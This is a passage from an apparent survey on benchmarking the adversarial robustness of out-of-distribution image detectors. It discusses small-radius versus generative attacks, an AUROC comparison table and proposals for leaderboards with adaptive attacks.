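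Testing 1,000 images from each of the seven datasets reduces the 15 days to about 25 hours. The standard error of each AUROC is then at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to separate most of the defences tested so far. Square Attack on those 7,000 images takes another 35 million forward passes for each network and radius, but no gradient computations.

Published results already give a lower limit on the joint attack's success rate. When Lorenz and colleagues ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, it fooled the classifier in 99.88% of cases, and the energy score's AUROC was 39.61%. By the same reasoning as for ImageNet, the detector flagged at most 42% of the attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate, so at least 58% were misclassified and accepted. They also report an FPR95 of 99.58%. If this is the share of attacked images accepted, as their text describes it, joint success was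 above 99%. If their code follows Zhang and colleagues and treats OOD as positive, it is the share of clean images flagged at a different threshold. Publishing the raw scores would show which reading is correct.

### Whether a small radius makes sense for OOD inputs

Karunanayake and colleagues question small perturbation radii because an attacker can replace an OOD image or change it visibly. They add that adversarial training has difficulty with such an attacker because it typically covers only a small region around each outlier.

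Yoon and colleagues developed a test for such an attacker. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. One version rotates, shifts, scales and shears an existing OOD image, another changes its colours, and a third uses StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the OOD test set, to make new images. The search treats high-scoring images as more probable:

$$p(z) \propto \exp\big(S(g(z))/T\big)$$

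The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. At each step, the search makes a small random change to $z$ and scores the new image. It always accepts the change if the score rises and sometimes accepts it if the score falls, which lets it escape local maxima. With $T = 1$ and scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it accepts a drop of one standard deviation 37% of the time. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps and kept the highest-scoring image from each.

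The following AUROC values use CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. CSI is a detector trained to recognise how images have been transformed.

| Detector | No attack | Radius 0.01, black-box | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% |
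| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

GOOD's guarantee covers small perturbations, and its performance drops close to chance when the attacker is allowed to rotate and shift the image. ATOM resists small black-box perturbations far better than outlier exposure does, but the two are equally weak against generated images of house numbers. CSI does best on the generated house numbers, probably helped by its training, yet its AUROC on generated portraits was only 48.4%.

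Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, the number of ID test images, out of 10,000, that the detector scores as more ID than the most convincing outlier found. For a version of ACET without adversarial training, MinRank fell from 3,348 on the original SVHN images to 0 on generated ones, meaning the search had found a house number that the detector scored as more ID than any CIFAR-10 test image.

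These results support the objection, but a small radius still has two advantages. First, it keeps the image OOD, because a barely visible change does not turn a house number into a truck. In a free search, a generator trained on CIFAR-100 could drift towards a CIFAR-10 class, so someone would have to inspect the images. Second, robustness within a small radius is a useful minimum requirement. An attacker who can choose any image can choose a slightly perturbed one, so a detector that fails within 8/255 also fails against this attacker.

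The best solution is probably to keep the fixed radius for the main ranking and add a separate ranking for generated OOD images. The second ranking would need fixed generators, fixed limits on rotation and colour, and a check that the images are OOD. It would be practical for simple detectors but not for all. At the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured, an MSP-based detector computes ten million scores in about 30 minutes and CSI takes 74 hours, not counting image generation.

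### Whether every OOD paper should report attacks

Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector to be tested against at least standard attacks on the classifier, the first level of their roadmap. They argue that a benchmark without attacks makes detectors seem more ready for the real world than they are. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to test with attacks, even when nobody is trying to fool the system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one directly.

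The main argument against a general requirement is that it would produce little information. With ordinary training, detectors tend to collapse under a proper attack. In *HALO*'s tests at 8/255, outlier exposure never exceeded 7.4% on any dataset, even with only one side attacked. If most detectors scored near zero, the results would not help anyone choose one for a wildlife camera. The weaker test that Lorenz and colleagues propose avoids this problem, but Carlini and colleagues consider attacks that ignore the defence to be of very limited use. A high score on such a test could even mislead readers, as the Mahalanobis score's 99.95% against PGD might.

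A rule based on the paper's claims would be more sensible. A paper that calls its detector robust or secure against attackers should have to report results on the full protocol. Other papers could state that they make no such claim, and could add the common attacks at 1/255 to show how quickly performance falls. On CIFAR-10, those attacks take about two hours per network on the reduced test set, so running time is not much of a reason to skip them, though on ImageNet it still is.

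### Whether a leaderboard can include adaptive attacks

If the set of attacks is fixed, designers may tune their detectors to it, even without meaning to cheat, by keeping the version that scores best. Carlini and colleagues warn of the same effect when designers train against an attack and then test with it. Keeping the attacks secret would make tuning harder, but outsiders could not reproduce the results, and designers would gradually learn what works through repeated submissions.

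A leaderboard could instead freeze each detector before the adaptive attacks begin. Each detector's designers would submit the network, the code and their own attack, and outsiders would then have a set period to submit perturbed images. The designers couldn't tune the detector to attacks that don't exist yet. Checking the submissions would be quick, because scoring all 103,664 images once takes about 19 seconds at the speed assumed above.

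Outsiders will not attack every entry equally hard. An obscure detector may rank above a famous one only because nobody has tried to break it. The maintainers could show the result under the common attacks and the lowest known result in separate columns, as RobustBench does, and report how much effort outside groups have put into attacking each entry. They could also withhold a rank until at least one outside group has attacked the detector. That would delay rankings, and somebody would have to pay outside groups or give them credit for the work.

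New attacks should also be run on older entries wherever the code allows. This would help most with detectors of similar design, since Yoon and colleagues found that outliers made for one detector often fooled others of the same kind. Outlier exposure and CSI, by contrast, each recognised the images that fooled the other. Yoon and colleagues also planned an online leaderboard for their generated outliers, to be updated as new detectors appeared. But a leaderboard that runs the same search on every new detector would still rely on volunteers for adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues doubt can be automated.
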